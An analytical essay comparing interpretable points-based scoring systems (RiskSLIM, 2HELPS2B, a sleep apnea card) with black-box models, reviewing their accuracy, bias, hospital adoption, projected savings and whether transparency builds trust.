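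Equivant, which makes COMPAS, replied that Dressel and Farid had misdescribed its product. It said that most of the 137 answers COMPAS collects concern a person's needs, and that the risk score has only six inputs. It also said the results confirmed the quality of COMPAS, since an AUC of 0.70 is the accepted standard for such tools. Neither point contradicts the finding that a two-item model does as well. A formula with six inputs also sounds rather like a scoring system, and Rudin thinks, based on the documentation, that COMPAS would be interpretable if its owner published it. Beating COMPAS is therefore a good reason not to pay for its secret formula, but it tells us little about the best complex models.

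The reply does weaken another of Rudin's arguments. She points out that each COMPAS survey has more than 130 entries, so if clerks mistype 1% of entries, over half of all surveys will contain an error. With 130 entries, the chance of at least one error is 73%. But many of those errors will not change the risk score if most entries do not affect it.

All of these models predict arrest, which depends on the police as well as the person. Many offenses never lead to an arrest, and some people the police arrest have done nothing. If officers patrol one neighborhood more heavily, its residents will have more past arrests and more future ones, so a model can predict their arrests accurately while overstating how often they offend. Publishing the points does not solve this. The RiskSLIM card, for example, adds a point for an earlier arrest under a local ordinance. Only about 1% of the prisoners had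 such an arrest, and 91% of them were arrested again within three years. That could reflect local policing or record-keeping as much as anything the prisoners did.

A transparent score can also carry racial bias without using race. ProPublica found that among defendants with no new arrest, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black people as medium or high risk, but only 23% of white people. Rudin criticizes a different part of ProPublica's analysis, a regression that seemed to show COMPAS scores depending on race. She argues that COMPAS could produce that pattern without using race, because age and criminal history are correlated with it. Her objection is fair, but the difference in error rates remains. Dressel and Farid's volunteers produced a similar difference, 37% for Black defendants and 27% for white defendants, without knowing anyone's race. A short card that relies on age and past arrests could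 easily do the same, though if the card is public, people can see which items are responsible and argue about them.

### Seizures

Struck, Rodriguez-Ruiz and colleagues (2019) made the most careful of the comparisons, in *Comparison of machine learning models for seizure prediction in hospitalized patients*. They had 7,716 continuous EEG recordings from three medical centers, and about one patient in six had a seizure while monitored. They trained a five-layer neural network, an elastic net regression and RiskSLIM on 60% of the recordings and tested all three on the remaining 3,087.

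RiskSLIM produced the 2HELPS2B score again, with the same items and points. This is only mildly reassuring because the database overlapped with the one used to build the original score and added just 2,289 recordings.

The researchers also simulated a one-hour screening recording. Using data on another 1,071 patients, they estimated which EEG findings would have appeared within the first hour and adjusted the outcome to seizures within 48 hours. "Low risk" in the table means a predicted risk below 5%.

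| Measure | Neural network | Elastic net | 2HELPS2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Full recordings** | | | |
| AUC | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Calibration error | 2.8% | 2.1% | 2.3% |
| Patients rated low risk | 38% | 31% | 43% |
| Low-risk patients without a seizure | 97% | 97% | 97% |
| **Simulated first hour** | | | |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Calibration error | 2.0% | 2.5% | 1.8% |
| Patients rated low risk | 43% | 28% | 48% |
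| Low-risk patients without a seizure | 97% | 99% | 97% |

The neural network ranks patients better than 2HELPS2B, and the difference is very unlikely to be chance (P < 0.001). But the difference is small. In 100 pairs, each with one patient who will have a seizure and one who will not, the network would order about two more pairs correctly. The elastic net also beats 2HELPS2B and is statistically indistinguishable from the network. So the loss in accuracy seems to come from reducing some 40 variables to six items with whole-number points, and almost none of it from using a regression instead of a neural network.

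Struck and colleagues prefer 2HELPS2B because it is easy to use and identifies the most low-risk patients, who could then come off monitoring. Per 1,000 patients with full recordings, it classes about 430 as low-risk, of whom 13 have a seizure. The network classes 380 as low-risk, of whom 11 have a seizure. But this advantage depends on the 5% cutoff. A hospital could raise the network's cutoff until it also classed 430 patients as low-risk. Since the network ranks patients better overall, it would probably miss no more patients with seizures than 2HELPS2B does.

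The comparison also starts only after trained readers have turned each EEG into a list of findings, and the neural network works from that list. Struck and colleagues think better algorithms would add little with these variables, but that new variables, perhaps from automated EEG reading, could help. SCORE-AI, a set of neural networks described in *From Annotation to Prediction*, already classifies routine EEGs about as well as experts do. Perhaps a network should read the EEG and a points table should convert the findings into a risk estimate.

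### Should anyone explain a black box?

In the 2018 article, Rudin and Ustun only doubt that black boxes are needed. In *Stop Explaining* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2019), Rudin recommends against using them for high-stakes decisions, even with explanations. These explanations are separate models built afterwards to imitate the black box. A perfect imitation would make the black box unnecessary, while one that agrees with it 90% of the time misrepresents it for one person in ten, and nobody can tell which people are affected.

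Matching every prediction would not be enough, because the imitation might base its predictions on different factors. It might classify a man as high risk because he is Black when the original model used his age and record. Explanations can also be too vague to help. Rudin shows heatmaps of the parts of a dog photograph that an image classifier uses, and the map for "Siberian husky" is almost the same as the map for "transverse flute".

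Rudin also argues that, on data with meaningful features, the supposed trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is mostly a myth. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on any fixed dataset. Understanding the models helped her team find errors in the data, and fixing those errors improved accuracy much more than switching algorithms did. Benchmarks don't measure this benefit because they keep the data fixed. This is a good point, but it is hard to weigh because a careful team using a black box can also find errors in the data.

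Rudin proposes that regulators forbid black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A weaker version would require sellers to report how well interpretable methods do on the same task. This seems easier to defend because it would produce the evidence that is missing for most commercial products, and nobody would have to decide in advance who is right about the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

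Much data has no readable features. Rudin agrees that a points table over pixels would be meaningless, and proposes building a different kind of interpretability into the network. She describes one that identifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of training images, such as a typical sparrow's head, and adding up the similarities. It was about as accurate as the ordinary networks it was based on. But a network determines what counts as similar, so a person can check this model much less thoroughly than CHADS2. She offers no comparable example for text.

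Other critics say explanations have uses that her argument does not cover, such as finding faults in a model. Researchers discovered that a network for reading chest X-rays had picked up on the word "portable", which revealed the type of machine. Rudin says that an interpretable model would have exposed this, "or even an explainable model", which seems to concede that explanations can find faults. She also accepts using black boxes to learn what accuracy is achievable, but objects to relying on them for the final decision.

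Counterfactual explanations, such as "With $1,000 less debt, you would have got the loan," can also tell people what they could change. The argument about imperfect imitations does not apply to them, because they do not imitate the black box and the lender can check them by running the model again. Rudin replies that many different changes might reverse a decision, and the lender does not know which would be easiest for the applicant. That is true, but it is a better reason to offer several options than to offer none.

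Some companies defend keeping their models secret by saying that people would game public ones. Rudin answers that a well-designed score should reward real improvement, so that raising one's credit score means becoming a better borrower. Gaming is hardly a concern for the rearrest cards, since people can't change their age or past arrests.

### Newer comparisons on tabular data

Both interpretable and black-box methods for tables of data have improved since 2018. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2025) compared seven kinds of additive model with seven standard machine learning methods on 20 datasets. An additive model fits one curve per variable and adds their values, so a person can read it as a set of graphs. The study found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, which supports Rudin's position. But additive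 models are far more flexible than a scoring system made of five whole numbers, so the result may not extend to scoring systems.

The strongest new black boxes are pretrained tabular models. *Accurate Predictions on Small Data with a Tabular Foundation Model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2025) describes TabPFN, a network trained on millions of artificial datasets so that it can make predictions on a new table within seconds, without the usual training. With default settings on datasets of up to 10,000 rows, TabPFN scored 0.939 and the best boosted-tree method scored 0.752. These scores are AUCs rescaled on each dataset so that the best method gets 1 and the worst gets 0, which can make a tiny difference in AUC look enormous.

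*TabArena* (2025), a benchmark of 51 datasets by Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, also found that pretrained models do especially well on small datasets, while boosted trees remain strong. Linear models ranked near the bottom. The apnea and seizure datasets are the right size for TabPFN, but none of the medical or criminal justice comparisons above includes a model like it.

"Often as accurate" is therefore a little too strong for short scoring systems in 2026. When experts have already turned the data into meaningful items, a good scoring system typically has an AUC 0.01 or 0.02 lower than the best method tested, and the gap can be larger when the outcome is rare. It is easy to test whether a pretrained model would widen the gap on these records, and anyone who wants to sell a hospital a black-box model should have to run that test.

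## Use in hospitals and the question of trust

Of the article's three main projects, the seizure score 2HELPS2B has the best record in practice, because hospitals have used it and some have measured the results. Very ill patients often have seizures with no visible signs, and doctors can detect these only by EEG. Continuous EEG requires machines, technicians and expert readers, all in short supply, so hospitals need a way to decide which patients can come off it.

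### The score and its validation

The name 2HELPS2B contains the whole card.

| Part of the name | Finding | Points |
|---|---|---|
| 2H | A repeating or rhythmic pattern faster than 2 hertz (twice a second) | 1 |
| E | Epileptiform discharges, which are isolated spikes or sharp waves | 1 |
| L | Repeating discharges or slow rhythmic waves on one side of the brain, or independent repeating discharges on both | 1 |
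| P | "Plus" features, meaning extra fast, sharp or rhythmic activity on top of such a pattern | 1 |
| S | Any earlier seizure, including a recent suspected one | 1 |
| 2B | Brief bursts of rhythmic activity that may be related to seizures | 2 |

Rudin and Ustun report that the team built the 2HELPS2B score from 5,427 recordings with 87 variables each, and that its AUC was 0.819 in cross-validation. In 2020, Struck, Tabaeizadeh Fesharaki and colleagues, in *Assessment of the Validity of the 2HELPS2B Score for Inpatient Seizure Risk*, tested it on 2,111 other patients at six medical centers. The AUC was 0.804, and the calibration error was 4.0%, within the 5% limit they had set for reliable clinical use.

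| Score | Predicted risk | Observed, original patients | Observed, new patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | under 5% | 3% | 4% |
| 1 | 12% | 12% | 15% |
| 2 | 27% | 34% | 34% |
| 3 | 50% | 52% | 55% |
| 4 | 73% | 71% | 75% |
| 5 or more | 88% | 84% | 93% |

This is a good result for a card that a doctor can memorize. The validation used new patients but was not fully independent, since several of the score's developers helped run it. Nearly half of the patients came from Massachusetts General Hospital, where one of those developers works.

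Doctors can't use a score calculated from two days of EEG to decide whether to record for two days. Struck and colleagues therefore recalculated it using only the first hour, leaving out patients who had already had a seizure by then. The calibration error hardly changed, at 4.2%. They then used the exact seizure times available at two of the centers to work out how long monitoring must last before the remaining risk, up to 72 hours, falls below 5%.

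| Score in the first hour | Overall seizure risk | Advised monitoring | Risk of missing a seizure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.1% | 1 hour | 3.1% |
| 1 | 12.0% | 12 hours | 4.0% |
| 2 or more | 26.6% | At least 24 hours | 3.1% |

A patient with a brain hemorrhage would score 2 if she had repeating discharges on one side of the brain and her arm had twitched rhythmically the day before. She would stay on the monitor for at least a day. With neither finding, she would score 0, and the monitor could go to someone else after an hour.

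The advice depends heavily on the 5% limit. Lowering the limit to 2% changes the times to 3.3, 29 and 30.3 hours, so a patient with one point would need more than twice as much monitoring. Optimization can't determine the right limit, because that depends on how bad a missed seizure is compared with a day of monitoring that another patient might have needed more. The advice also doesn't cover patients whose doctors want an EEG for other reasons, such as judging the chance of recovery after cardiac arrest.

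Someone must read the EEG before calculating a 2HELPS2B score, because five of the six items are patterns in the recording. Struck and colleagues advise hospitals to train their EEG readers in the standard terminology before using the score. In *Clinical manifestations and outcomes associated with a high 2HELPS2B score*, Nonaka, Neshige and colleagues (2024) say that the need to read the EEG can make the score challenging for doctors who do not specialize in epilepsy. They looked for signs that such doctors could see at the bedside and found that, among 78 emergency patients, abnormal muscle tone and eye deviation were associated with scores of 2 or more.

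2HELPS2B makes only the last step, adding up the points, transparent. A family doctor can check the addition but not whether a wave on the screen was an epileptiform discharge. A second specialist can at least see from the card which findings to recheck.

### Effects on monitoring

Duke University, where Rudin works, reported the largest effect. Kingery writes in *Simple Machine Learning Scorecard for Seizures is Saving Lives* that after a year of use at the University of Wisconsin and Massachusetts General Hospital, monitoring time per patient had fallen by 63.6%. According to the same article, this let the hospitals monitor nearly three times as many patients and saved $6.1 million, and four more hospitals had started using the score.

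Kingery gives no patient numbers, starting durations or costs per hour, and the paper he cites for the method is not a study of these savings, so readers can't check his figures, though they may be right. "Nearly three times as many" follows from the 63.6% reduction: if each patient needs 36.4% of the old time, the same hours cover 2.7 times as many patients. But a hospital that monitors that many patients has not cut its total monitoring hours, so it can't also count the full reduction as money saved.

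Duke's projection of $54 million a year in savings covers every hospital in the country, but it is only about nine times the saving reported for two hospitals. Either those two account for a surprisingly large share of the possible national savings, or the two figures are based on different assumptions.

*Optimization of continuous EEG monitoring in the inpatient setting* (Valaparla, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) reports data showing a more modest result in Texas. The team added a template to EEG reports at three campuses that gave the patient's score, seizure risk and recommended monitoring time. They aimed to cut monitoring by 30% for patients with scores of 2 or less, and reported a 22.5% reduction.

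That percentage matches a comparison of the highest month before the change (28 hours in December) with the lowest month after it (21.7 hours in February). Using all the months, the average fell from 27.0 hours to 22.6, or about 16%. But this may be too harsh, because the earlier group included six patients with a score of 3, and the later group had relatively more patients with a score of 2. The figures for each score avoid that problem:

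| Score | Before | After | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.4 hours | 16.4 hours | 1 hour |
| 1 | 27.6 hours | 22.0 hours | 12 hours |
| 2 | 30.8 hours | 26.0 hours | 24 hours |

With the same mix of scores in both periods, the fall is roughly 20%. There was no control group, the baseline lasted only two months, and the epileptologists were getting training and reminders at the same time, so the card may account for only part of the fall. Practice does seem to have kept changing, since 12 low-scoring patients were monitored for more than 24 hours in January and none were in April.

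Valaparla and colleagues say that none of the low-scoring patients had a seizure. This is partly because they excluded patients who had seizures during monitoring. But all 18 patients excluded for this reason after the change had scored above 2 in the first hour, which is reassuring. The absence of seizures among low-scoring patients is still a little odd. After the change, 47 patients scored 1 and 38 scored 2, and at the card's stated risks about 16 of them should have had seizures. Shorter monitoring could have missed some, but the card probably overstated the risk for these patients, most of whom were not in intensive care. A hospital with different patients should check the percentages before relying on them.

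At the University of North Carolina, the intensive care doctor and the EEG reader began discussing each patient's score once a day. Whalen, Aseem and colleagues (2022) studied 235 patients from before and after this change in *Application of the 2HELPS2B Score for Seizure Detection in the ICU*. Monitoring time fell significantly only for patients with a score of 0. Seizure detection did not change in the low-risk and moderate-risk groups but fell markedly in the high-risk group. The sample was too small to show whether doctors were missing seizures or had different patients, which the researchers named as the main question to answer.

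Clio Rubinos, a member of that team, gave a more settled account in a 2025 VJNeurology interview, *The 2HELPS2B score*. She said that monitoring had fallen only for patients with a score of 0 and that overall seizure detection was not significantly different. She also described a neuroscience institute in Mexico City that has only one machine, where a colleague uses the score to decide when to move it to the next patient. The benefit could be much larger there than in a rich hospital, though Rubinos said the analysis of results was still to come.

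None of this confirms the claim in Duke's headline that the score saves lives. Even the effect of continuous EEG on survival is uncertain. *Utility and rationale for continuous EEG monitoring* cites two observational studies, covering over seven million hospital discharges in total, that linked it to fewer deaths in hospital. But patients who get continuous EEG may differ from others in many ways. *Adult Critical Care Electroencephalography Monitoring for Seizures* describes a Swiss randomized trial of 364 patients in which continuous EEG detected more seizure activity than two 20-minute recordings, but mortality after six months was similar.

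### Shorter recordings and new uses

Many hospitals have no continuous EEG. In *Predicting Seizure Risk from Routine Electroencephalographs in Medical Intensive Care Units* (2025), Hsiao, Chang and colleagues applied the score to 670 routine recordings from one hospital in the Taipei area, most of them 20 to 30 minutes long. The AUC was 0.881 for predicting seizures within 24 hours and 0.841 for predicting seizures before the patient left intensive care. No patient with a score of 0 had a seizure within 24 hours.

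These AUCs are higher than in the original study, which is surprising for such short recordings. Much of the performance comes from one item that needs no EEG, a history of seizures. That history was on record for 79 of the 86 cases followed by a seizure within a day and for 216 of the 558 others, which gives the item an AUC of about 0.77 by itself. The records also show a clinical seizure during the hospital stay for all 295 cases with a seizure history, so the researchers may not have recorded history and outcome separately. Most of the seizures they counted were convulsions, but the score is mainly meant to find seizures that nobody can see. The study is encouraging for hospitals without continuous EEG, but it is weak evidence that half an hour of recording is enough to rule out silent seizures.

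Sato and colleagues have also tried the score on short recordings, in a multicenter study cited in *Association of the 2HELPS2B Score With Impaired Recovery of Consciousness* (Roosemberg, Bolaños and colleagues, 2026). Roosemberg and colleagues used the score to study recovery in patients who stay unconscious after sedation ends. Four of nine patients with scores of 2 or more showed no improvement in intensive care, compared with one of 24 with lower scores. They say this does not establish the score as a way to predict recovery. A short public card is easy to try on new questions, but its percentages have to be tested for each new use.

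### The sleep apnea projection

For the sleep apnea card, Rudin and Ustun offer an estimate of benefits instead of results from use. They imagine running the card automatically on medical records across the United States, and they count only the car crashes that treatment would prevent. The calculation goes like this:

1. About 13 million Americans have untreated apnea, and the card detects 61.4% of them, or 8.0 million.
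2. Of these, 70% accept treatment, which makes 5.6 million.
3. Untreated apnea raises a person's yearly chance of a crash from 3.9% to 9.8%, so treatment prevents about 330,000 crashes a year.
4. At $17,800 per crash, the benefit is $5.9 billion. Including quality of life, it is $20.3 billion.
5. The card also flags 1.6 million people without apnea. Each has a $1,000 sleep test, which costs $1.6 billion (the manuscript's appendix says $1.53 billion, but its own inputs give the higher figure).

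The net saving is then $4.3 billion in the first year, before counting sleep tests for the 8.0 million people who do have apnea. They need the test too, because nobody knows in advance which of the flagged people are ill. Their tests cost $8.0 billion, which results in a first-year economic loss of about $3.7 billion, though there is still a gain of $10.7 billion if quality of life is counted.

Later years look better, since patients who stay on treatment keep having fewer crashes and don't need another test. On these assumptions, the program would recover its loss during the second year. But the calculation leaves out the cost of treatment. Crash savings come to about $1,050 per treated patient per year, so any treatment priced above that would cost more than it saves by preventing crashes. It might still be worth paying for, because apnea does other harm.

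A more serious problem is that Rudin and Ustun assume the 91% of Americans outside their "at-risk" group would never screen positive. The card flags any man with a single risk factor, such as being 60 or over, and roughly 30 million American men are that old. The number of people flagged must be several times the projected 9.6 million, and testing the older men alone could cost about $30 billion. The card might still be useful in a sleep clinic, where doctors have already chosen whom to examine, but the national savings are not credible as calculated.

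### The other projects

The adult ADHD scale has six questions about everyday behavior, such as how often a person leaves their seat in meetings. It is more transparent than 2HELPS2B in one respect, because the person being screened supplies the answers and can see them. For the Clock Drawing Test, patients draw a clock with a digital pen, and software measures and scores the drawing. Rudin and Ustun say the resulting score is far more accurate than earlier published scoring systems for the test, and call it promising for early detection of cognitive impairment. They give no figures on clinical use for either project.

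Rudin and Ustun wrote that the Laura and John Arnold Foundation was building a large dataset from court records and had asked them to create a risk score with RiskSLIM. They name no court that had used one of their scores, and Kingery's later list of the method's successes contains only medical screening tests, so neither source gives evidence of use in court.

### Does transparency create trust?

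The article has "toward trust" in its title, but its experiments measure accuracy, calibration and whether models meet users' requirements. Its information about trust comes from the doctors who helped build the models. The sleep specialists, for instance, considered their limits on the card's size and the signs of its point values vital to their trust. This is useful for knowing what experts ask for, but it doesn't show that other doctors trust the finished card or make better decisions with it. *Transparent Machine Learning Models for Predicting Seizures in ICU Patients*, INFORMS's page for the seizure project's 2019 award, describes trusting a model enough to act on it as a challenge, but doesn't report a test of whether the score met that challenge.

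Doctors should trust a score only when it is right, so they need to recognize when to overrule it. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Daniel Goldstein and colleagues tested whether readable models help with this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), a series of preregistered experiments with 3,800 participants. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model. The model used either two features or eight, and only some participants could see its formula as well as its output. The models' predictions were practically the same, so any difference in behavior had to come from the presentation.

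People who saw the formula with two features were better at working out what the model would predict, but they did not follow its predictions more closely. When the model made a large mistake, for example on a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, people who could see the formula were worse at noticing and correcting it. The researchers thought the extra information may have overloaded these participants.

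These experiments are good evidence against the idea that transparency alone produces well-placed trust, but they are weaker evidence about hospitals. The participants were not experts, nobody's health depended on their answers, and a neurologist who has used the same six items for years might not find them distracting. Still, the participants missed a kind of mistake that matters in hospitals, where a doctor has to notice when a patient is unusual in a way the card doesn't cover.

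In the 2025 Texas study, doctors could see the score, the risk and the recommendation, but they still monitored patients with a score of 0 for an average of 16.4 hours instead of the recommended 1 hour. This could reflect distrust, habit or good judgment. Valaparla and colleagues noticed that most of the low-scoring patients with long recordings were in intensive care after cardiac arrest, where doctors may have wanted the EEG for prognosis. Heavy sedation was another reason to continue monitoring.

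The results from Texas and North Carolina can't show how much transparency contributed, because the card wasn't compared with a black box in either state. A hospital could find out by giving all its doctors the same risk estimates but showing the points to only half the doctors. The test would have to include cases where the estimate is badly wrong, because otherwise the doctors who simply followed the estimates would look best.

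Defenders of transparent models can reply that the main benefit of a points table is letting people check a prediction afterwards and appeal against it, rather than winning their trust at first sight. Glenn Rodriguez could have done this with a public version of his COMPAS score. Similarly, if a chart wrongly lists an earlier seizure and the first hour of EEG is otherwise clear, anyone with the 2HELPS2B card can see that the correct advice is 1 hour of monitoring, not 12.

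The apartment experiments don't refute this reply, because they tested whether people notice a model's bad predictions while using it, not whether people can find a false entry in their own record when they have time to look. But the reply does depend on somebody having the card, the record and the right to object. An unconscious patient has to rely on relatives or a second doctor to check the record and object, and a prisoner needs a parole board willing to reopen the case.
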